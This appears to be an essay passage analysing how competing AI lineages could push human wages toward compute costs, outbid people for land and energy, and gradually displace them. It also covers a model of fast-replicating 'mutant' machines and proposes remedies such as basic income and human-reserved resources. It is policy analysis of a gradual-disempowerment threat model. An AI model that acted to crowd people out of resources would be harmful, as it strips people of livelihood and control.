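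Suppose an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2 of compute. If several lineages compete for the job, they push both the price and the bookkeeper's wage towards $2 an hour, or $4,000 for a 2,000-hour year. If a monopolist charged $15 an hour, the wage would be near $15. Competition among AI lineages therefore helps people who buy AI's work but hurts people who live by selling their own. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes the same result in a world with cheap substitutes for workers and strong property rights, where owners of capital become very rich and wages may fall below what a person needs to live.

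The earlier example with three lineages shows how this could happen even if no single AI threatens everyone's work. There, a generalist could survive beside either of two specialists but not beside both. Similarly, people might have enough to do alongside a lineage that writes programs or one that drives lorries, but not alongside both.

People also need land and energy, and AIs may outbid them for both. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats humans and machines as two kinds of entity that each use part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply. Very productive machines can produce enough to support more people than before. But how much people get depends on how much they own or control, and the danger comes from resources in fixed supply.

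Machines that copy themselves too fast could make matters worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't reliably recognise "mutant" machines that copy themselves too fast, market prices no longer direct resources to the right uses. In a hypothetical case where ordinary machines only replace themselves and mutants make 5% more copies per generation, mutants would rise from 1% of all machines to 57% in 100 generations.

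*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume people won't challenge the AI systems that displace them. This objection is reasonable, since people still vote, command armies and own the data centres. But resistance can put whoever starts it at a disadvantage. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a firm that keeps human managers may lose to faster rivals, and a country that removes AI from its army may be unable to defend itself. The early stages of displacement may also be hard to recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AIs that work alone.

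Korinek lists three possible remedies: a regular income that covers people's basic needs, property that only humans may hold, and efforts to steer technology toward helping people. If some land and energy were reserved for people, they wouldn't have to outbid any AI for it. Divided power makes such a reserve harder to keep. If one country set aside a fifth of its energy for people and an equally large rival set aside none, the rival would have 25% more to spend on AI. Unless the two could agree on a common minimum and check that both kept to it, each would be under pressure to reserve less.
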